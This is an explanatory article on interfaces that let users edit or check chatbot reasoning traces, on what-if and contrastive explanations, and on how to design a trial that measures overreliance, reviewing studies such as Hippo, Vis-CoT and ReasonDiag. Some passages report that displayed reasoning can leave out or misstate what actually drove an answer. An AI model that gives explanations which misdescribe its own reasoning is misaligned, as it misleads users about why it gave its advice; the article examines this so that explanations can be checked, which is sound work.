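GPT-4o sorts the trace into topics and marks the points where the reasoning depends on something only the user knows, such as her budget. Hippo pauses at each of these points to ask her for that information. She can answer or skip the question, and she can add, edit, delete or regenerate any part of the tree. Hippo then puts the edited text where R1's own reasoning would normally go, and R1 writes its answer from there.

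Sixteen people tried Hippo on one dilemma and a plain-text version on another. The dilemmas were whether to step in when ageing parents can't manage their money but don't want help, and whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food without asking. People could edit the reasoning in the plain-text version too, which makes the comparison fairer than one with text they could only read. They rated nine statements from 1 to 7, and six of the average ratings are below.

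| Statement about | Editable text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the reasoning | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

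The gains in control and sense-making are the best supported. With nine ratings, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006 (0.05 ÷ 9), and the p-value for the gain in confidence is well above that. The statement about control covered only whether people could easily control the intermediate steps, so a high rating doesn't mean they could control the answer.

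Pang and colleagues write that Hippo lets users quickly identify and interrupt erroneous generations, but they did not measure how many errors users caught. They could hardly have measured this, because the dilemmas in the study have no agreed right answer.

People might also check an answer less carefully after helping to shape it. Seven participants were more cautious about the final answer with Hippo, seven were less cautious, and two reported no difference. One participant who had spent more time on the reasoning trusted the response to match their feedback, though a response can do that and still be wrong.

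Much of the benefit may have come from Hippo's questions rather than editing. Everyone answered the questions, but people rarely edited the tree while it was growing unless Hippo asked them something. With the plain text, only four people added their own experiences or opinions, and one said they knew they could edit but didn't know where to start.

In one session, a participant told Hippo that their friends sometimes "gaslight a little", and the new answer included advice on what to do if that happened. An ordinary chatbot could have asked what the friends were like and used the reply in the same way, but Pang and colleagues did not compare Hippo with a chatbot that asks such questions. The questions also had a drawback, since one participant felt that a model that needed so much confirmation couldn't be very good.

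### Do people correct more mistakes?

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) used problems with right answers. Its system draws the model's reasoning as a graph. Users can flag a doubtful step, *prune* a step and everything that follows from it, or *graft* on a step of their own and have the model continue from there.

In one problem, a farmer has 15 cows and 23 chickens, sells 6 cows, buys 8 chickens, and wants to know how many legs are on the farm. The model correctly worked out that 9 cows and 31 chickens have 98 legs, then added the farmer's two legs and answered 100. A user corrected the answer to 98 in less than 15 seconds by removing the step about the farmer.

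The study had 24 participants with a background in computing or a related field and used Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model. One control group could read the model's reasoning but could only accept the answer or regenerate everything. This group got 74.8% of school mathematics problems right, compared with 91.7% for people using Vis-CoT. On planning problems, such as scheduling a conference, the figures were 68% and 92%. Vis-CoT users also finished faster on average (285 seconds compared with 411), and their trust in the system was 4.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8.

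Pather and colleagues do not report the size of each group, the number of problems each person worked on, or any significance tests. The study also had no group that solved the problems without AI. University students can do most school mathematics, and grafting lets them type in the correct step themselves, so the 91.7% may partly measure their own arithmetic. We can't tell how much they gained from editing the model's reasoning.

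The trust scores have a similar problem, because the study didn't report whether people trusted right answers more than wrong ones. It makes sense to trust an answer more after correcting it, but Pather and colleagues acknowledge that a user could steer the model towards a wrong answer she already believes. They give only the final accuracy, so we can't tell how often an edit turned a right answer into a wrong one.

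A larger study measured how well people find errors, though its participants could not edit anything. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates each judged ten solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read ordinary text, and the others used buttons to move through the solution as highlighted text, lines of simple code, or a graph.

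| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted text, step by step | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called them all wrong would have scored 90% in the first column, higher than any group. We can't tell from that column whether the interactive formats made students better judges or just more suspicious. The second column is stronger evidence, because a suspicious student still had to pick the faulty step out of four to seven. On this measure, students using each of the three interactive formats did significantly better than those reading ordinary text.

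The study can't show which feature helped, because the interactive formats also added colour coding and a summary of the problem. Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall test result, to two decimal places, for accuracy, error location and time, which can't be right for all three. Their separate tests of each format against ordinary text favour the interactive formats for accuracy and error location but not for time.

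Students rated how engaging they found their format, but not how much control they felt. The simple code got the highest engagement ratings, while students with the graph found the most errors. The difference in accuracy between these two formats was not significant, so this is only weak evidence that the most engaging interface may not be the best for catching mistakes.

### Software that points to the faulty step

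Software could help the participant who didn't know where to start editing. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool built for this purpose. The tool splits a trace into sentences and looks for errors in each. It checks factual claims against web pages and translates logical steps into formulas that a program can test. When it finds an error, it also marks the later steps that depend on it.

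ReasonDiag's warnings are often wrong. Across 13 traces, it caught an average of 80% of the faulty steps, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were faulty. (Both averages come from the published results for each trace.) An existing prompt that asks a model to find errors caught fewer of the faulty steps, 66%, but 43% of the steps it flagged were faulty.

One mistaken warning can lead to many more. A 150-step trace contained the correct claim that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers. The fact-checker found a related but different claim online, rejected the correct one, and flagged a run of 18 steps as a result. A user who edited every flagged step would damage sound reasoning.

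Chen, Sritharan and colleagues designed ReasonDiag to help people diagnose errors, so it doesn't regenerate the answer. It lets people trace a run of warnings back to the first one and read the evidence for it, which should help them dismiss false alarms. The researchers interviewed 16 people who used the tool and concluded that it helped them identify errors and their causes.

### When an edit misses the cause

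In most popular chatbots, users don't see the raw reasoning trace. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues checked seven providers in March 2026. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users a summary, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw trace.

Editing a summary doesn't change the reasoning trace it summarizes. If the system sends the edited summary back to the model, the model treats it as new text and reasons again from there. The new answer may be better, but the user can't tell whether her edit fixed the original mistake or just led the model to the answer she wanted.

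Even a raw trace may leave out a factor that determined the answer, as the tests with planted hints showed. If a web page promoting one brand influenced the recommendation but doesn't appear in the trace, it will remain in the model's input even if the cyclist edits every step.

An edit can also conflict with the user's own message. The cyclist might change step 1 to "The peak train carries all bikes" to find out whether she could have a hybrid. But the rule in her message still allows only folding bikes. If the model follows the message and recommends a folding bike again, she may conclude that the train's rule made no difference. She should have changed the rule in her message instead.

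How much an edit affects the answer depends on how the system produces that answer. Vis-CoT takes the answer from the end of the graph, so once the user had pruned the farmer's legs, the answer had to be 98. In Hippo, R1 reads the edited trace and writes a new answer, which may not reflect the edit. Pang and colleagues did not systematically analyse how R1 responded to users' changes. When a user points to a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights parts of the tree that GPT-4o has matched to it by meaning. Pang and colleagues point out that this highlighting does not show that the reasoning caused the sentence.

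A more direct approach is to let users change the evidence behind a claim. Suppose the assistant ruled out electric bikes because of a two-year-old price list it found online. In an *editable evidence chain*, the cyclist could replace the old list with a current one and have the assistant answer again. The system must remove the old list from the model's input, because if it only removes the citation from the screen, the model can still use the old prices.

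Changing the evidence has an advantage over editing a trace, because the model reads the evidence even if the trace misdescribes its reasoning. But if a user changes the price list and the answer stays the same, that doesn't prove the list was irrelevant, because the model may have found the same prices on another page or learned them in training.

### When the answer would have changed anyway

Because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, a new answer may have nothing to do with the edit. Suppose the model discusses the stairs in step 2 70% of the time and road comfort the other 30%. If it discusses the stairs, it recommends a light folding bike, and if it discusses comfort, it recommends one with larger wheels.

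In the first run, the assistant discusses the stairs and recommends the light bike. The cyclist then rewords step 1 without changing its meaning. The system discards the later steps and the model writes them again, so there is a 30% chance that it now recommends larger wheels. If it does, she will probably think her edit caused the change.

If she had made an equally meaningless edit to step 3, the system would have kept step 2, and the recommendation would have stayed the same. After trying both edits, she might wrongly conclude that step 1 matters and step 3 doesn't. The recommendation changed after the edit to step 1 only because the model had more to rewrite, which gave it more chances to change its answer.

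Even when an edit does change the meaning, one new answer is weak evidence that the edit caused it. Suppose the cyclist thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular edit matters. If it does, the model will recommend larger wheels 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, 30% of the time. After seeing that recommendation once, she should put the chance that the edit matters at

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

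The evidence is even weaker if a user tries several edits and remembers only the one that seemed to work, because more attempts make a chance success more likely. CELL's long searches can turn up accidental contradictions for the same reason.

Regenerating the same steps without the edit would show how often the answer changes by chance. Neither Pang and colleagues nor Pather and colleagues report such a comparison. This matters less for Vis-CoT when a user has a correct solution to a mathematics problem, because she doesn't need to know whether her edit or chance produced it, but it matters to a user who wants to learn what influences the assistant's advice.

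### Changing the input instead

What-if controls became common with classifiers and other models that work on tables of data. The What-If Tool, for example, lets a user change an applicant's income and see whether the model still refuses the loan. Most such models always give the same output for the same input, so a different result must come from the change. Later systems such as TalkToModel let people ask what-if questions in conversation.

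*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared conversational explanations with a dashboard. Its 306 participants each judged ten loan applications. For each one, they decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw a classifier's prediction and decided again. The classifier was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the prediction. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including a what-if control and a counterfactual showing the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. The other three groups got the same explanations through a chat. In the first version, people chose questions from a script. The second also steered them towards the three features they had considered most important in their own decision. In the third, they could ask GPT-4 anything, and it ran the explanation tools for them.

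The table shows how often people switched to the classifier's prediction when they had first disagreed with it.

| What people had | Switched when it was right | Switched when it was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 35% | 43% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 71% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 77% | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat about their own reasons | 52% | 74% | 64% | 45 min |
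| Chat with GPT-4 | 48% | 89% | 63% | 62 min |

With every interface, people became more likely to accept the classifier's predictions, especially the wrong ones. The GPT-4 group gave up correct decisions significantly more often than the dashboard group and spent almost three times as long on the study as people who saw only predictions. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The figures for wrong predictions are imprecise because the classifier made only about three mistakes in ten applications.

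Conversation did not give people a significantly better understanding of the system or significantly more trust in it than the dashboard did, although the paper's abstract reports both benefits. The dashboard and both scripted chats made people rate the system as more understandable and predictable than the prediction alone did. People who talked to GPT-4 were significantly worse than the other groups given explanations at naming the features that mattered most to the classifier.

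He and colleagues suggest that the interfaces created an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand a system better than they do. In further analysis, people who reported more understanding and trust also tended to rely on the system too much. This fits the suggestion, but people already inclined to trust the system may have given higher ratings and followed it more often.

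The study also can't show what the what-if control contributed, because people had four other kinds of explanation. GPT-4 ran the conversation in one group, but a classifier made all the predictions, so the results are evidence about using a language model to explain another system. A chatbot that explains its own advice might affect people differently.

### A single value or a range

What-if controls require users to choose which values to test. A counterfactual explanation can give them a value instead, but a single value can mislead. For example, a doctor who reads that a blood pressure of 110 would have been low risk may assume that 120 would not. Given a range such as "from 119 to 129", she would know that 120 is also low risk, but she could still make the same mistake about 118.

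Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested counterfactual explanations that gave either single values or ranges on 236 people. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, estimated Dutch house prices from ten features. One group saw no explanations, and another saw scores for how much each feature mattered. The other two groups saw counterfactuals that described how a house would have to differ for the model to estimate its price at €50,000 less. One of these groups might read that the estimate would drop by that amount if the living area were 95 square metres, and the other that it would drop by that amount for any area from 90 to 100 square metres.

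The experiment had three stages:

1. People saw 20 houses with the model's estimates and any explanations, then guessed the true prices. Those with ranges guessed significantly better than those with no explanation, but those with single values or importance scores did not.
2. They saw 20 more houses and guessed both the true price and the model's estimate before seeing either. No type of explanation made a significant difference to either guess.
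3. For 30 further houses, they chose whether to use the model's estimate, which they couldn't see, or their own. Three features were hidden for half of these houses.

When all the features were visible, people who had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations. Single values and importance scores had no significant effect. When three features were hidden, every group chose the model more than half the time, and the groups did not differ significantly.

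Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three types of explanation in the first stage, yet they conclude that ranges are clearly superior to the others. Ranges produced a significant gain and single values a smaller, non-significant one, but this does not show that ranges work better.

It is also unclear whether the extra reliance was justified. People tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates than when they chose the model's, so choosing the model more often probably improved their results on average. But people should also be able to tell when the model is likely to be wrong, and the second stage suggests that ranges made them no better at predicting its estimates. In the third stage, they had to choose before seeing the model's estimate, so they couldn't reject an unusually bad one. Röber and colleagues write that a study would need to vary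 the model's accuracy to show whether this kind of trust is warranted.

### What-if tests with a chatbot

A cyclist who wants to know whether her budget ruled out an electric bike can change £900 to £1,200 in her message and send it in a new conversation. Like replacing a source, this changes what the model reads, so the test works even if the displayed reasoning is inaccurate. The result is harder to interpret than a test on the loan classifier, because the chatbot might answer differently even if she sent the original message again. The new reply may also recommend an electric bike, drop a warning about theft and sound more certain all at once, leaving her to decide which changes matter.

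What-if tests also show only how the assistant's answer depends on what she tells it, so they can miss an error in the information it already has. Suppose a suitable electric folding bike now costs £850, but the assistant is using old prices that start at £1,100. She tries budgets of £900, £1,000 and £1,200, and it recommends an electric bike only at £1,200. The answers are consistent, so she may become more confident in the assistant and start saving up for a bike she could already afford. She would have to look up the price to find the mistake.

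## How should a contrastive explanation be built and tested?

An assistant could run the what-if tests for the cyclist. Suppose a developer adds a button labelled "Compare with another option" under each recommendation. When the cyclist presses it, the assistant has to find out which option she means, explain why it recommended the folding bike instead, and check that explanation before showing it to her. The developer also needs to test in a trial whether the feature helps users.

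### Finding the foil

Asking the user is the surest way to learn the foil. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), which covers systems that plan sequences of actions, notes that a user who says which plan she expected can get a shorter explanation. But she may raise another alternative after each answer, so one explanation can turn into several rounds of questions.

The timing of the question matters too. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people generally dislike getting AI support after they have made a decision. With the button, the cyclist only has to say what else she is considering, which may annoy her less than committing to a choice and then reading a criticism of it.

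Predicting the foil saves the user the effort of supplying it, but requires data on what people choose in the same situation. Buçinca and colleagues could collect that data for seven exercises, but a chatbot gets questions of every kind. In some fields, a standard choice can serve as the foil instead. Buçinca and colleagues cite Jacobs and colleagues, who found that clinicians would like to see an AI system's suggestion compared with the existing standard of care.

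The easiest foil to obtain is the model's own runner-up. The developer can find it by running the same message many times and taking the second most common recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues call this kind of foil "model-centric", because it need not match anything a person would consider. If 20 runs produce 18 folding bikes, one hybrid and one electric bike, there is no clear runner-up, and the bus doesn't appear. A runner-up is more useful as a warning. If the hybrid came up in nine of 20 runs, the cyclist should know that the recommendation was a close call.

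A sensible design predicts the likely alternatives and asks the user to choose one. The button opens a short list, such as the hybrid, the electric bike and the bus, followed by "something else". She answers with one tap, or types a few words if the prediction is wrong. If she has already mentioned an alternative, the assistant can skip the question. Letting her choose also prevents the assistant from comparing its recommendation with an option that is easy to beat.

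### Running the model to check the contrast

Suppose she taps "hybrid", and the assistant drafts the explanation that the peak train carries only folding bikes. This is a self-explanation, so it may be wrong about the model, and a better prompt may only make it sound better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at proposing edits that changed their own answers. But guiding the models with a rationale in the prompt made their edits smaller and closer to the evidence people would pick, but less faithful.

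The developer therefore needs to change the train's rule in her message and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program with a function that returns a random whole number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model usually said 2 to 9. The program called the inputs "max" and "min". The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies with those names, and in one of 30 when they were changed to "a" and "b". Other names fitted the same explanation, since "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

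One run before the edit and one after can't support a conclusion like this. If the assistant recommends the folding bike 70% of the time regardless of the train's rule, the two runs will show a switch away from it 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3), even though the edit had no effect.

For the bike, a better check has four steps:

1. Change only the train's rule, so that "carries only folding bikes" becomes "carries all bikes".
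2. Run the original message and the edited one 20 times each, starting a new conversation every time.
3. Do the same with a harmless edit, such as a different name for the station.
4. Label each reply by the option it recommends, and count the labels.

The results below are invented.

| Message | Folding bike | Hybrid | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Train carries all bikes | 5 | 13 | 2 |
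| Different station name | 17 | 1 | 2 |

Changing the rule lowered the folding bike's share from 90% to 25%, a fall of 65 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.23

so the true fall is probably between 42 and 88 points. The formula is rough for so few runs, but chance is a very unlikely explanation for a change this big. If the folding bike had a 70% chance in both versions, a fall of 50 points or more would turn up less than once in a thousand checks.

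The number of times the assistant recommended the hybrid also matters, because the cyclist asked about the hybrid. If the assistant had recommended the bus 13 times in response to the edited message, the train's rule would have affected the answer without explaining why the assistant preferred the folding bike to the hybrid.

The test includes a harmless edit because any change to a prompt can disturb the output. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that a model's output should in theory always be the same when its *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token, is zero. In practice it varies. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with identical prompts, and in 57% when the prompts were altered. Most of the wording stayed the same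 across the identical runs, so few of those differences would have changed a recommendation. But comparing an edited message only with exact repeats of the original would still exaggerate the effect of the edit.

Counting recommendations also works better than measuring how much the text changes. *LLMbench* (2026) presents a tool that can repeat a prompt up to 20 times or make trivial changes to it. In one example, the reply to a prompt with an added full stop had only a 33% word overlap with the original reply. Measuring word overlap would therefore make the full stop look like an important reason for the answer.

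Karvonen and colleagues count a claim about an edit as true if the edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 points, and false if it changes it by 15 or less. They also filter out edits that change several things at once. In the bike example, replacing "I catch a train" with "I drive" would remove the train's rule, but it would also change the rest of the journey. The electric bike's price and weight, however, might each be enough to rule it out, so changing either one alone would have no effect. The assistant should then change both and, if that has an effect, cite both.

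A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues, with 5 to 15 edits, cost about $1 to $2 when Claude Opus chose the edits, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. Spending $1 to $2 on every chatbot reply is too much, but it may be reasonable when a user presses a button for an explanation before spending £900. The check on the train's rule needs only 60 short replies, and the assistant can reuse the 20 runs of the original message if the user asks about another option.

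There seems to be no easy way to tell which edits matter without running the model. Karvonen and colleagues gave one model three tools for reading another's internal activity, and none of them made it better at predicting which edits would matter. They did not let it test the edits directly, though they point out that anyone who can run the model could do so.

### What to tell the user when the check fails

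If the check fails, the developer could quietly drop the comparison and show the usual reasons for the folding bike. The cyclist would then probably assume that the train's rule decided the matter, although the developer has evidence that it didn't. The interface should report the result instead, in words like these:

| Result of the check | Wording |
|---|---|
| Large shift to the hybrid | "The train's rule made the difference. With a train that takes any bike, this assistant recommended the hybrid in 13 of 20 test runs." |
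| Little or no change | "The folding bike suits the train's rule, but changing the rule barely affected the recommendation. We don't know what did." |
| Something in between | "The train's rule may have had some influence, but our tests were inconclusive." |
| Original answers vary | "This was a close call. Given the same message, the assistant chose the folding bike 11 times and the hybrid 9 times." |

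The second wording keeps the train's rule as what Miller calls a justification but drops the claim that the rule caused the recommendation. The third will be fairly common with only 20 runs. If the folding bike has a 70% chance of being recommended and an edit has no effect, its share of the runs will still change by more than 15 percentage points in over a fifth of checks. More runs would make such changes less frequent.

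Neither the check nor the cyclist's own what-if tests can reveal that the assistant is using out-of-date information. The first wording should therefore link to the train company's current rules, and the developer should find out whether people take "20 test runs" to mean that somebody has checked the advice itself.

### Designing the trial

Microsoft's *Contrastive explanations*, an entry in its toolkit for designers, recommends showing a case for and a case against an AI output, and warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire. Its own example shows one way this could happen. The example uses this true claim: only one spacecraft has visited Neptune, and Neptune has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's case against it is that Neptune has 14 known moons and that this contradicts the claim. The entry points out the faulty reasoning, but a hurried reader might miss the error.

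*Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil, 2025) gives product teams three goals. In the online version, Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, these are to help users form a realistic picture of the system, signal when they should verify an answer, and make verification easier. The compare button could serve all three by showing that answers vary, flagging close calls and linking to the train's rules. To test whether verification aids work, the framework suggests usability tests that measure accuracy, time and satisfaction.

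The trial should report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations, and record satisfaction without treating it as evidence of better judgement.

In the trial, each participant would read 20 travel cases like the cyclist's and either accept the assistant's recommendation or choose another option. The researchers would write cases with one clearly best option, and would give everyone the timetables, prices and train rules to consult. They would assign participants at random to three groups:

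- One group sees only the recommendation.
- Another also sees a one-sided explanation.
- The third sees the recommendation and the checked contrast.

The two explanations should be about the same length and draw on the same facts. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might come from extra reading or better information. All three groups should also say which other option they would consider, because thinking of an alternative may itself make people more careful.

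The wrong recommendations should be mistakes the assistant really makes, since planted errors may be easier to spot. In some, the participant's foil should be the right answer. In others, the contrast should pass the check but rest on a false fact, such as an outdated train rule. If the feature backfires, it will probably be in this second group.

It is harder to decide how often the assistant should be wrong. Palod and colleagues chose 50% because, with a nearly perfect system, people who trust every answer do well whatever explanation they see. But people who find that half the answers are wrong may become warier than ordinary users, and Microsoft's framework notes that rare mistakes may be harder to detect. Four wrong answers in 20 cases, or 20%, is a compromise. An error rate of 10% would be more realistic for many assistants, but each person would have to read 40 cases to see four mistakes.

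The researchers should record how long each decision takes, because catching a few more errors may not be worth doubling the time. After the 20 cases, participants should solve five new ones without the assistant, and another five a week later, because Buçinca and colleagues tested people only immediately afterwards. Participants should fill in a questionnaire on how much control they felt after the first five unaided cases, and the researchers should treat the answers as a separate result.

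### How many people the trial needs

To choose a sample size, the researchers have to say how large an effect they want to detect. The compare button gives a different kind of explanation from Palod and colleagues' for-and-against text, but the fall they found in accepted wrong answers, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is a reasonable one to plan for. The number of judgements of wrong answers that each group needs is

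*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With 0.542 and 0.469, *n* is about 732.

Each person judges four wrong answers, but those judgements aren't independent, because a trusting person tends to accept all four. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of

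1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3

to about 952 judgements. Dividing by four gives 238 people per group, or 714 for the three groups.

If the true fall is 7.3 points and the correlation is 0.1, a study with about 25 people per group, like Palod and colleagues', would detect the fall only about one time in seven. Its estimate could also be much too high. If the true fall were half as large, the trial would need about 950 people per group.

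With 238 people, the trial would also produce about 3,800 judgements of right answers in each group. On the same assumptions, that is enough to detect a fall of about 5 points in accepted right answers, which would show that the contrast was making people reject good advice. If the trial found no difference in accepted wrong answers, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so the contrast could still be making people accept slightly more of them.

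### Users who seldom ask why

Participants in a trial know they have to judge each answer, and researchers often pay them for being right. In ordinary use, the cyclist may never press the button.

Chat logs suggest that most questioning comes from a minority of conversations. Biswas and Lin studied 18,847 conversations in which users responded to at least five checkable claims or recommendations. In the most sceptical tenth, users asked for support or disputed the answer more than 70% of the time, compared with 28.7% across all the exchanges in the study. Of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, 14.0% were in this sceptical group, compared with 5.2% of those that began with a writing request. Most of the button's use would probably come from people who already question answers.

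Persuading a user to question one answer may not make them question the next. Users were 25.5 points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, but most of that gap reflects differences between conversations, because some users or topics produce more questions throughout. Within conversations, Biswas and Lin's estimates of the gap ranged from −2.9 to 7.6 points, depending on the method and the length of the conversation.

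The form of the output may matter too. According to Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index*, when the chatbot Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or code, users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to ask it to explain its reasoning and 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts. Some may have tested the code or read the document closely outside the chat, which the logs wouldn't show.

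An optional feature can therefore do much less in practice than in a trial that shows it to everybody. If it lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 percentage points among people who open it, but only 10% do, the average fall across all users is 0.73 points. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about 100 times as many judgements, or 73,000 wrong answers per group, before allowing for repeated judgements by the same person. Comparing people who open the feature with those who don't would be easier but misleading, because people who open it are probably more careful anyway.

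The developer also wouldn't know which live answers were wrong. If 10% were, researchers would have to check 730,000 answers per group to find 73,000 mistakes, and would still need to ask users what they did next.

A second, smaller trial could at least measure how many people press the button. Participants would plan a whole week of travel with the assistant, with the bike as one decision among many, and nobody would ask them to judge its answers. Half would have to press the button to see a contrast. The others would see one automatically whenever the 20 runs of their message gave closely divided answers, so the contrast would also reach people who never ask why.
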